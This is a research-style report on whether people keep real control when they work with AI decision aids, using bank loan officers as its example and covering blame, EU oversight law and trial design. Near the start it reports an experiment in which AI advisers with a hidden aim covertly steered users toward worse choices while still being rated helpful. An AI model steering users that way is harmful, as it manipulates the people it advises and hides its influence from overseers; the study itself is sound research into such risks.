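### Why contented users may still have little control

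If half of these experts felt that a recommendation was mainly theirs, a survey of satisfied loan officers will not show who makes the bank's decisions. People can feel that a recommendation is theirs because they typed the instructions, read the results and signed the report, even when the agent makes the choices that determine the answer.

People can also be pleased with advice that works against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues on everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. The 233 participants rated their options before and after consulting one of three AI advisers. One adviser was neutral. The other two had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and one of these also used established influence techniques.

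The two advisers with a hidden aim raised the odds that people preferred a worse option roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial decisions, 87 and 79 per cent of participants called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral one. The lower ratings gave some information, but a company that saw 87 per cent of its users call an adviser helpful would probably be pleased and would have no reason to suspect that the adviser was steering them.

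Experience does not reliably make people better at noticing what influenced them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, recounts a study in which researchers gave estate agents and students listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement. IT之家 reports that in the Anthropic trial, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the AI agent's influence.

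Expertise may help more when there are wrong answers to find. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, 20 professionals used an agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions, so completion alone was a misleading measure of their work. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced, and finished less as a result.

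### When nobody says "I don't know"

An officer who checks decisions needs to be able to say that the file does not contain enough to decide. Otherwise the officer will approve or refuse an application that should have gone back for more information. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test how the mere availability of an AI answer affects that willingness.

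The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and participants could always decline to answer. They chose details that rarely appear in written sources, so the AI system nearly always got them wrong. The researchers wanted an unreliable AI because switching from "I don't know" to a reliable AI's answer would have been sensible.

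In the first four experiments, participants in the AI groups could ask for an answer, and in the last, it appeared automatically. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | 36% | 6% |
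| Replication of the first | No | 44% | 3% |
| With confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% |
| With confidence ratings | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| With reminders of the stakes | No | 32% | 2% |
| With reminders of the stakes | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| With automatic advice | No | 35% | 1% |
| With automatic advice | Yes | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people with AI answered more questions but got only 9.2 per cent right, compared with 27.5 per cent for people without it. Some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. They were also far more confident, at 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without AI.

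People with money at stake asked the AI less often, and more of their answers were right. Marcoccia and colleagues take this as a sign that AI had reduced people's willingness to use their own judgement more than their ability to do so. But most of the effect remained. In the experiment with confidence ratings, people could have declined all six questions and lost nothing, yet the published averages imply that those with AI lost about 38 cents and those without it about 8 cents.

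The effect may be larger or smaller in a bank. The participants answered trivia questions with little at stake, and nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. A loan officer can also consult a file, whereas the participants had only their memory of a film. But officers have even more reason to accept an answer from software that is usually right, so they could be especially likely to miss the few files that should not be decided yet.

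### Deciding first and being made to think

The obvious remedy is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the advice. Gomez, Unberath and Huang (2023) note in *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement* that showing the recommendation first can anchor people to it. Consistent with this, participants in the hiring experiment by Zysk and colleagues who had rated the applicants first moved only slightly towards the AI's rating.

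Deciding first does not guarantee independence, though. In the Anthropic trial, people who had already taken a side often abandoned it when the agent disagreed. The results may differ because the hiring participants saw only a rating, while the analysts worked with an agent that could argue. Deciding first is also hard when an agent carries out a long task, because some choices only come up along the way. An analyst could at least write down the main choices, such as what to measure and which farms to include, before the agent starts.

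A stronger approach is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept the AI's advice. They may have to enter their own answer first, wait for the recommendation, or ask for it. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such designs reduced over-reliance on the AI. But people liked them less, and gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A company that chose among these designs by user satisfaction would therefore tend to pick the one that reduced over-reliance the least.

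Gomez and colleagues found the reverse combination. Their participants had to identify uncommon birds, a task most could not do alone. Those who helped produce the AI's recommendation, by supplying features they could see in the picture, agreed with the AI more and thought better of it and of the collaboration. More agreement is good if the AI is accurate. But people who cannot recognise the bird cannot catch the AI's errors either, so being involved made them more likely to agree with the AI but no better at checking it. Requiring them to guess first would not help much, since that works only when people know something about the task.

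According to IT之家, the Anthropic trial's researchers suggest changing the agent itself so that it presents the strongest argument for each side, or asks for the user's view before giving its own. Turner proposes giving the agent standing instructions to point out each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. These ideas are attractive because they take little time, but the trial did not test them. An agent that argues both sides can still argue one better than the other, and a user in a hurry may skip both arguments.

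Another option is to hold officers accountable by telling them that someone will review a sample of their decisions. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to make errors by following an automated aid. Such reviews work only if officers can do something about a bad recommendation, and otherwise mainly prepare them to take the blame.

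### Signs that approval is only nominal

The coin flip in the Anthropic trial is also the best test for an organisation to use. A bank could take 200 old applications and give each to two officers, telling one that the software recommends approval and the other that it recommends refusal. If the officers approved 85 per cent of the files when told to expect approval and 25 per cent when told to expect refusal, the recommendation would make a difference of 60 percentage points. The difference would be zero if they ignored the recommendation and 100 points if they always followed it.

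Override counts and the ResQu share cannot distinguish an officer who reads and agrees from one who never reads. The bank can tell them apart by reversing a sound AI recommendation, because only the officer who reads the file will object. The bank should run this test only on old or invented files, so that no applicant gets a false result.

Other signs are easier to collect in daily work:

| Sign | Suggests nominal approval | Why it can mislead |
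|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Officers almost never reverse a recommendation, even on unusual files | The software may be right, and the officers may have checked |
| Corrections among overrides | Reversals are right no more often than chance would explain | The bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid |
| Response to planted errors | Officers pass test files with an obvious fault | The fault may not be visible in the information they have |
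| Time per case | Officers take less time than reading the file requires, or equally long for easy and hard files | A file can be open on the screen while nobody reads it |
| Authority to refuse | Officers need permission to say no, or miss their targets if they do | Written rules may grant a power that nobody dares to use |

A test needs a reasonable number of planted errors. If an officer misses all 10 errors in a test, the bank can be fairly sure that the officer catches fewer than about 26 per cent of such errors, but not that the officer catches none. Some test files should also contain too little information for any decision, to check whether officers send them back or accept the software's recommendation.

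Dividing working hours by the number of cases often shows whether a reviewer has time to read each one. An officer who approves 300 files in a seven-hour day has an average of 84 seconds for each, even without breaks. If the files are 12 pages long, even a conscientious officer cannot read them in that time, and the fault lies with whoever set the workload.

The bank should first check whether officers have authority, because the other signs mean little without it. Douer and Meyer describe a "double bind" in which an operator has the duty to control a process but lacks the power to do so. The bank can look up the last 20 times an officer refused to follow the software and see whether each refusal stood, how long it took to be accepted, and what happened to the officer. If no officer refused in a year of lending, the bank should ask officers what they think would happen if they did.

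## Assigning blame, credit and legal responsibility

When people share a decision with an AI system, responsibility does not necessarily fall on whoever did the most work or had the most influence. A loan officer may have to answer for a bad loan despite having no real power to refuse the software's recommendations. The officer may feel less responsible than before the software was introduced, yet the customer may still hold the officer responsible for everything.

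### How responsible people feel

People tend to feel less responsible for a decision when they share it with another person. *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2019) tested whether sharing it with a computer has the same effect. The experiment had 399 participants in Jena, mostly students. Deciders could either give everyone €10 or take €12 and leave a powerless recipient €2. Some deciders chose alone. Others had a partner, either a person or a computer, and the selfish split went ahead only if both chose it. The computer chose selfishly as often as people had in an earlier round, and the deciders knew this.

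According to the 2018 working paper on the experiment, deciders with a human partner rated their responsibility for the outcome 14 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who decided alone. Deciders with a computer partner gave ratings about 2 points lower than those with a human partner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sharing a decision with a computer therefore seems to reduce people's sense of responsibility about as much as sharing it with a person. Sharing had no significant effect on how guilty people expected to feel or on how often they chose selfishly, but with only about 60 deciders in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

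People who decided with a partner felt less responsible than those who decided alone, even though either partner could still prevent the selfish outcome by choosing the fair split. Similarly, an officer who can stop a payment may feel that stopping it is partly the software's job.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, a dissertation from Karlsruhe, Hüholt (2026) studied people who could hand over a moral decision completely. In two experiments, participants could choose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net to protect one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Depending on their group, they could also leave the choice to an AI system or to another participant. In the first experiment, with 800 participants, 17 per cent of those who could delegate to AI did so, compared with 7 per cent of those who could delegate to a person. The second, with 4,843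 people in the United States and Germany, also varied whether the donation was real and asked participants to rate responsibility from 1 to 5.

| Possible delegate | Delegated a hypothetical donation | Delegated a real donation | Responsibility, if they decided themselves | Responsibility, if they delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 26% | 30% | 4.13 | 3.13 |
| Another person | 21% | 16% | 3.97 | 3.21 |

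People who delegated felt less responsible, especially if they had delegated to AI. Hüholt leaves open whether delegating made people feel less responsible or whether people who felt less responsible were more willing to delegate. The ratings also combine how responsible people felt with how responsible they wanted to be and how much moral obligation they felt.

Few people admitted to using AI to avoid responsibility. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who delegated to a person gave this reason, compared with 19 per cent of those who delegated to AI. Because more people delegated to AI, the numbers were almost equal, at 12 and 13 people respectively. The most common reason people gave for choosing AI was that they expected it to make a better decision.

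Hüholt suspects that this belief is partly an excuse. In the second experiment, people who could delegate to AI rated its moral abilities at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. People who could delegate only to another person rated AI's moral abilities at 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt assigned people to these groups at random, so the real stakes probably caused the difference. But the difference is small and doesn't prove that people were looking for an excuse.

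An earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, which Kirchkamp and Strobel describe, had the opposite result. When delegating a decision that affected someone else, about 73 per cent of participants chose a person and 27 per cent chose an algorithm that behaved just as people had. Observers could reward or punish participants for this choice, and rewarded delegation to a person more than delegation to the algorithm. Nobody judged Hüholt's participants in this way. People may be more willing to delegate to AI when nobody judges them for it, although the tasks in the two studies also differed.

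### An overseer with one button

A system can leave a person formally in charge but restrict what they can choose. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten short videos. Each time the drone met a problem, such as bad weather, the screen showed six actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system had disabled the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The correct action was among those left in every video except the last, where every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt.

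People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had understood the situation less and contributed less to the crash. These feelings did not detectably differ among people with two, four or six actions. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. However, only people with a single action, and so no choice, made better decisions than those with all six.

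The last crash also shows that felt responsibility can be misleading. Nobody could have prevented it by choosing a different action, but people with six buttons still felt more responsible than people with one. They may, however, have had the whole session in mind when they answered. A company could exploit this by giving overseers several options that make no difference. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that they should not satisfy legal requirements for human oversight.

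People who feel less responsible may also check less carefully. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people classified prices with recommendations from an AI. Explaining the recommendations directly reduced how often people gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. But the explanations also increased trust in the AI's competence and led people to assign it more responsibility, and both were associated with more of these errors. The researchers randomised only the explanations, so it is less certain that trust and assigned responsibility caused more errors.

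Even a household appliance can change how responsible its user feels. *Responsible Automation* (2024) compared a robotic vacuum cleaner with a manual one in a laboratory study of 57 people. Users saw the robot as acting more on its own and themselves as less competent, and both perceptions helped explain how responsible they felt for the result. A sense of responsibility matters more at a bank than in housework, because the bank needs its officers to care whether a payslip is forged.

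### Whom other people blame

Outsiders judge differently from the people who made the decision. Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian (*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars*, 2020). In the cars with two drivers, one steered and the other was supposed to correct mistakes. Either driver could be a person or a machine.

If the first driver was on a safe course and the second swerved into the pedestrian, people mainly blamed the second driver, whether human or machine. But if the first driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, both had made a mistake, and people blamed the human more than the machine. This gap appeared in all five studies, although its size varied a great deal.

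| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human, on a scale from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Two drivers in every car | 786 | 17 |
| Shared cars, with one-driver cars for comparison | 382 | 17 |
| Choice between killing one person and killing five | 389 | 4 |
| Crash described in a realistic newspaper article | 375 | 11 |
| Newspaper article, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 3 |

The small gap in the representative sample deserves the most weight when predicting how the public will react. It suggests that people tend to blame the human slightly more, but other details of a real crash could easily outweigh that tendency.

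People also blamed the machine less when a human was present. When a machine drove and a second machine failed to correct it, the machines received an average blame rating of 68. When a human had the second role, the driving machine's rating fell to 57 for the same mistake. A manufacturer could therefore benefit from having a human supervisor in the car even if the supervisor prevented no crashes.

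Sharing a decision with an AI can also reduce the blame a person receives. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) described a driver whose AI assistant gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The 746 participants rated how responsible the driver and the assistant were, from −100 to 100. After a crash, they rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant had been active than if it had been inactive, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. When the driver avoided a crash, the driver's rating was 43 points lower with an active assistant, and the assistant's was 137 points higher.

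The active assistant received far more credit than blame. Participants held it about as responsible as the driver for avoiding a crash, but 68 points less responsible than the driver for having one. They still described it as a tool. In a follow-up with 194 people, participants did not give a warning device without AI a similar share of the responsibility. The driver's average rating still fell by 17 points when that device was active, so a device without AI may also excuse a driver somewhat. AI more clearly made participants willing to hold the device itself responsible.

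Delegators may benefit in the same way. According to Hüholt, *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) found that people are punished less for a bad outcome if they delegated the task to a machine than if they delegated it to a person. A shopkeeper whose AI agent sends a supplier the wrong order might therefore get more sympathy than one whose human assistant makes the same mistake.

### The moral crumple zone

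A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who operate automated systems can serve a similar purpose, except that they protect the technology. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the moral and legal blame, despite having had only limited control.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Newspaper headlines blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that this explanation left out the control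 room's designers and the managers who had kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. American accident investigators found that the driver had been distracted by a phone, but also criticised Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly. Someone watching the road might have braked in time, but Uber had given the driver the kind of monitoring job that psychologists had warned about since 1951.

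Such cases show that a moral crumple zone can occur, but not how often, because Elish chose accidents that illustrate the idea. Experiments provide a better test. The most direct support comes from *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022). Participants put most of the blame on the driver even though, as TU Delft's news item on the study reports, they recognised that the driver had become less able to avoid the crash, so they were not simply overestimating the driver's control.

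The hypothetical crashes studied by Awad and colleagues only partly support the idea that the nearest human always absorbs the blame. People partly excused the machine when a human had also failed, but they mainly blamed the machine when it swerved into a pedestrian while a human was driving safely. The studies did not vary how difficult it was for the human to step in, so people may have assigned the human extra blame because they believed the human had a fair chance to prevent the crash. The AI driving assistant reduced the driver's share of responsibility. The evidence therefore suggests a narrower conclusion, that people are quick to blame a supervisor who fails to intervene. A bank officer who signs recommendations has this supervisory role.

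### Responsibility and satisfaction with the result

People who help to make a decision might be more satisfied with a good outcome and less satisfied with a bad one. Botti and McGill (2006), in *When Choosing Is Not Deciding*, found this pattern when they compared consumers who had chosen for themselves with consumers for whom someone else had chosen. The pattern appeared only when the options differed enough for people to feel responsible for their choice. The research did not involve AI.

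If the same applies to AI, someone who carefully compares three hotels with an agent's help should be especially pleased with a good room and especially annoyed by a noisy one. Simply approving the only hotel the agent offers should have little effect on how they feel about the room.

*The impact of human-AI collaboration types on consumer evaluation and usage intention* (Yue and Li, 2023) examined how an AI's role affects people's opinion of it. In one experiment, 176 people read about a car that either drove itself or took over only in emergencies. They also learned either that its owners always arrived safely or that one had crashed while using the feature. In another, 169 people imagined that ChatGPT had either written a document for them or improved one they had written, and that their superiors had accepted or rejected it. Participants rated the AI from 1 to 7.

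| What the AI did | Outcome | AI in the main role | AI assisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drove the car | Good | 6.10 | 5.86 |
| Drove the car | Bad | 3.01 | 4.43 |
| Worked on the document | Good | 6.05 | 5.80 |
| Worked on the document | Bad | 3.83 | 4.85 |

When the AI had the main role, its rating was about a quarter of a point higher after a good outcome than when it assisted, although the increase for the car just missed statistical significance. After a bad outcome, its rating was more than a full point lower. If the document figures are accurate, having ChatGPT write the text would produce a higher average rating than having it assist only if superiors accepted at least 80 per cent of the documents. A company with unreliable software would therefore protect its reputation by giving users a share of the work.

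In the document experiment, the responsibility people assigned to ChatGPT statistically explained part of this pattern, while perceived control did not. This fits the consumer research, since people's judgments of whoever seems responsible become more extreme. But Yue and Li measured opinions of the AI, whereas Botti and McGill measured satisfaction with the outcome, and the two can move in opposite directions. A user whose own document fails despite ChatGPT's help may be more upset about the failure but less angry at ChatGPT. A company that asks users only about its product would notice the reduced anger but miss that they are more upset about the outcome.

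Sharing a decision with AI also gives people something else to blame, which could protect them from the disappointment that Botti and McGill found. Hüholt cites a study by Dong and Bocian (2024) in which people assigned more responsibility to AI for their own wrongdoing than for other people's. A user who takes the credit for good outcomes and blames the AI for bad ones would get much of the pleasure of choosing with less of the regret. The evidence that a share in the decision can make good outcomes more pleasing is therefore stronger than the evidence that sharing it with AI makes bad outcomes worse. Both are predictions from related research, because none of these experiments gave people real outcomes from shared and fully automated decisions and then measured their satisfaction.

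### What the law requires in December 2026

European law already restricts fully automated decisions, but its detailed rules on human oversight of high-risk AI do not apply yet.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

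The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives a bank a reason to have someone sign off on them. European data protection authorities have therefore stated in guidelines that token involvement does not count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The ruling on SCHUFA's credit scores closed another gap by treating the score itself as the decision when the lender relies on it heavily.

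The EU's AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems, which include software for credit scoring and recruitment, between two kinds of company. Under Article 14, the provider, which is the company that develops the system, must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

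Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The bank, rather than the individual officer it employs, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses such a system to make or help make decisions about them.

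Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as many medical devices. Until 2 December 2027, a bank that gives its officers no authority to overrule a credit score may breach Article 22 of the GDPR, but not yet Article 26 of the AI Act.

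The AI Act does not give people a right to compensation, and the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries and damaged property caused by defective products, but does not cover purely financial losses, such as a refused loan.

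In the United States, juries decide many malpractice cases, so a doctor's liability depends partly on what ordinary people consider reasonable. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested these judgements with 2,000 American adults. Each read about a patient who was harmed after a doctor followed or rejected an AI system's treatment advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, doctors gained no similar advantage by rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

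This gives doctors a reason to follow AI whenever it recommends the usual treatment, even if they have noticed something unusual about the patient. They may not feel free to overrule the AI, even when they are formally allowed to. But real verdicts may differ, because participants judged short descriptions without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors.

### Matching answerability to influence

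A common principle is that people should answer for an outcome to the extent that they could affect it. Faas and colleagues describe two more precise conditions for moral responsibility. The person's actions must have contributed to the outcome, and the person must have understood the situation well enough to act differently.

An officer's answerability should depend on their power, meaning whether they had the time, information and authority to do better. This is different from the share of influence measured by the earlier calculation of causal responsibility. An officer who signs everything unread has a measured share of zero, so if answerability followed that share, the officer could escape it by never opening a file. An officer with an hour for each file should answer for missing an obvious forgery. If the bank allowed only 84 seconds, whoever set the workload should answer for most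 such mistakes.

A bank can settle much of this before anything goes wrong by asking who could prevent each kind of error:

| Error | Who could have prevented it | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The officer misses a visible forgery despite having enough time | Officer | Careless checking |
| Officers approve files unread because they have too many | Manager who sets the workload | Making the check impossible |
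| The score is wrong for self-employed applicants | Software provider, and the bank if it could have tested the score | Poor design or inadequate testing |
| The cut-off excludes people who would repay | Credit committee | The choice of cut-off |
| An applicant gets no explanation | Bank, and the provider if it withholds information | Failing to explain the decision or to obtain the facts |

One objection is that someone must always be answerable for an error. The rule seems to leave a wrongly refused applicant with nobody to turn to if the provider could not have foreseen the error, the officer could not have spotted it and the committee chose a reasonable cut-off. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Naming the officer as responsible would at least give the applicant someone to complain to.

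The applicant needs an answer, but the bank is better placed than the officer to give it. The bank chose to use the software, profits from it and can stop using it, so it has power over the arrangement even if nobody there could have prevented this particular error. It can explain the refusal, reconsider the application and pay compensation without finding an employee to blame. Employers already pay for many of their employees' mistakes on similar grounds. Blaming an officer who could not have acted differently would be unfair to the officer and would not give the applicant a better remedy.

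The rule could also encourage people to give up power to avoid responsibility. Awad and colleagues worry that drivers might learn to leave a machine's mistakes uncorrected so that the machine gets the blame, and mention a suspicion that some judges rely on risk scores for similar reasons. To prevent this, the rule has to treat handing over a decision as a decision itself. A manager who removes the officers' right to overrule the software is then responsible for the errors they would have caught. An officer who has that right but never uses it is still responsible for not acting on the forged payslip in the file.

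## Testing a shared design against full automation

Even after a bank decides who is responsible for each kind of error, it may not know whether its loan officers would be less satisfied if the software decided alone. Published experiments have conflicting results, and few involved people doing their own jobs, so the bank has good reason to run its own test. Suppose it is considering a slider that lets officers adjust a credit score by up to five points. It wants to know whether the slider would make them more satisfied and whether they would trust the software to the right degree.

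### Four groups of officers

The bank takes 60 past loans, some of which ended in default, and randomly assigns officers to four groups, or "arms". All officers review the same files in the same weeks, and first rate each applicant themselves.

| Arm | What happens after the officer's rating |
|---|---|
| Full automation | The officer sees the software's score, which decides the case, and knows that the rating does not count |
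| Shared | The officer sees the score and can move it by up to five points before it decides the case |
| Officer alone | The officer's rating decides the case, and no score appears |
| Dummy control | The officer sees the same slider as in the shared arm, but the original score decides the case |

The difference between the shared arm and full automation is the slider's overall effect. If officers with the dummy slider are more satisfied than officers under full automation, the likely reason is that they believe they have influence. Any further gain in the shared arm comes from actually having influence. Earlier experiments with dummy controls could not separate these two effects because they had no working control for comparison. The officer-alone arm shows whether officers want the software at all, since they might prefer the slider to full automation but like working without a score even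 better.

Officers under full automation also enter ratings, so that the bank does not mistake boredom for a wish for control. But the results then apply only to designs in which officers judge first.

Applicants need a separate test, with invented applications.

### The ethics of a control that does nothing

The dummy arm deceives people about their own influence. Researchers already use milder deceptions. Musicò, Fraboni and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction in human-DSS interaction is interactively modulated by broad DSS representations*, told participants that simulated decision aids were real systems under development, and their university's ethics committee approved the study. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed people a staged video of a self-driving car that seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and explained afterwards that nobody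 had been in danger.

A dummy slider is defensible only if no real decision depends on it, so the bank should use closed files. Officers may find it hard to refuse their employer, so participation should be voluntary and managers should not see individual results. The bank should also explain the deception at the end and let officers withdraw their data. A flat payment is fairer than a bonus for accuracy, because officers with the dummy slider cannot affect the decisions.

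The bank could avoid lying by telling everyone beforehand that some sliders may be disconnected, but this would weaken the sense of control that the dummy slider is meant to create. Either way, before revealing which sliders worked, the bank should ask officers how much influence they thought they had. If those with the dummy slider suspected that it did nothing, the bank can learn little from their satisfaction about the effect of feeling in control.

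### Choosing a trust questionnaire

Researchers most often measure trust in AI with a 12-statement scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate statements such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system" from 1 to 7. Experts who reviewed the scale for George Mason University's scale database note that its developers tested single words, did not report how they turned them into statements, and may never have tested the statements. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the scale skews answers towards positive ratings. This bias should affect each arm about equally, so it is less of a problem for comparing arms than for concluding from an average of 5 out of 7 that officers trust the software.

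The scale may also combine two different attitudes. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people rate a chatbot and a self-driving car after watching videos in which one behaved well and the other badly. Two scores, one for the seven positive statements and one for the five negative ones, fitted the answers better than a single score from distrust to trust, although the negative wording may have caused part of the split. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two groups of statements but consider the overall average usable, because it fell when a system was less trustworthy and predicted whether people intended to use the system. The bank can easily report both scores, which can show whether officers with low trust distrust the software or just don't know it well yet.

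McGrath and colleagues also offer a three-statement version, which is short enough to repeat every week. They tested it only with descriptions of imaginary systems, and none of its statements concerns integrity. The scale in *Development and validation of the Trust in AI Scale (TAIS)* would suit applicants better, since they may doubt the bank's motives and it has separate parts for integrity and unbiasedness. Some scales are specialised, such as the one for AI health advice by Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2025) in *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)*. Scores from different scales are not interchangeable, so the bank should use the same one throughout.

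The bank also has to make clear what officers are rating. "The system" could mean the software or the whole procedure, including the officer, and in the officer-alone arm there is no software to rate. The bank should therefore ask separate sets of questions about the score, where there is one, and about how the case was decided.

### Following right and wrong advice

A questionnaire cannot replace a record of what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. Their answers therefore explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

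The bank should count right and wrong recommendations separately. In this invented example, officers who can reject the software's advice receive 100 recommendations, 80 of them right. They see either the score alone or the score with a written explanation.

| | Score alone | Score with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 64 | 72 |
| Right advice rejected | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong advice followed | 8 | 16 |
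| Wrong advice rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 76 |
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 5.0 |

With the explanation, officers could hardly tell right advice from wrong, though the bank might consider it an improvement because it raises trust and leaves accuracy unchanged. Officers who saw only the score followed 80 per cent of the right advice and 40 per cent of the wrong advice. With the explanation, they followed 90 and 80 per cent. If a recession then reduced the software's accuracy to 60 per cent and officers kept following right and wrong advice at the same rates, they would make 72 correct decisions out of 100 with the score alone and 62 with the explanation.

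Experiments have found milder versions of this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But they did not make people better at catching errors. People overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without.

People can also reach the same answer as the software without relying on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe two measures that use the person's first answer to deal with this. For yes-or-no decisions, the formulas in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) amount to:

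relative AI reliance = times the person switched to right advice ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer ÷ times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

A design change can make people more likely to adopt correct advice but less likely to keep their own correct answers. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people were more likely to adopt correct advice when explanations included examples than when they only listed the features behind the advice. But people shown examples were less likely to keep their own correct answers than people who got no explanation. The sizes of both effects were very uncertain.

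According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers who test calibration directly usually vary how trustworthy a system is and check whether reliance changes to match. The bank can do this without building a second system if its score is less accurate for self-employed applicants than for salaried ones. Officers with calibrated trust should then follow the score less often for self-employed applicants.

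### Satisfaction and continued use

The bank should ask officers how satisfied they are with the process before they learn how the loans turned out, and how satisfied they are with the outcome afterwards. Otherwise, an officer who has learned of several defaults may give a good process a poor rating.

Musicò and colleagues measured how strongly results affect such ratings. Their 101 participants, mostly young and well educated, considered 40 imagined situations, such as choosing shoes for a day in Rome when a thunderstorm was possible. Each time, the participant chose, a decision aid chose, and the participant learned which choice prevailed and how it turned out. Satisfaction with the outcome averaged 79.6 out of 100 after good results and 37.1 after bad ones. It averaged 68.6 when the aid agreed with the participant and 48.1 when it disagreed.

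The gap for disagreement probably includes annoyance at being overruled, because the analysis included only disagreements in which the aid's choice prevailed. Musicò and colleagues also collected cases in which the participant's choice prevailed, and comparing the two would have helped show how much having the last word matters.

Consistency had a much smaller effect. Good results were about 4 points more satisfying when they came from an aid that usually did well, and disagreement was about 4 points less satisfying when it came from an aid that usually agreed. These effects are also less certain. The analysis tested 15 effects, and even if none of them existed, 15 independent tests would produce at least one "significant" result about 54 per cent of the time. The effects of results and agreement would easily remain significant after a correction for this, but those of consistency would not.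 However, the aids differed little, agreeing with participants either six or four times in ten, and a larger difference might have had a larger effect.

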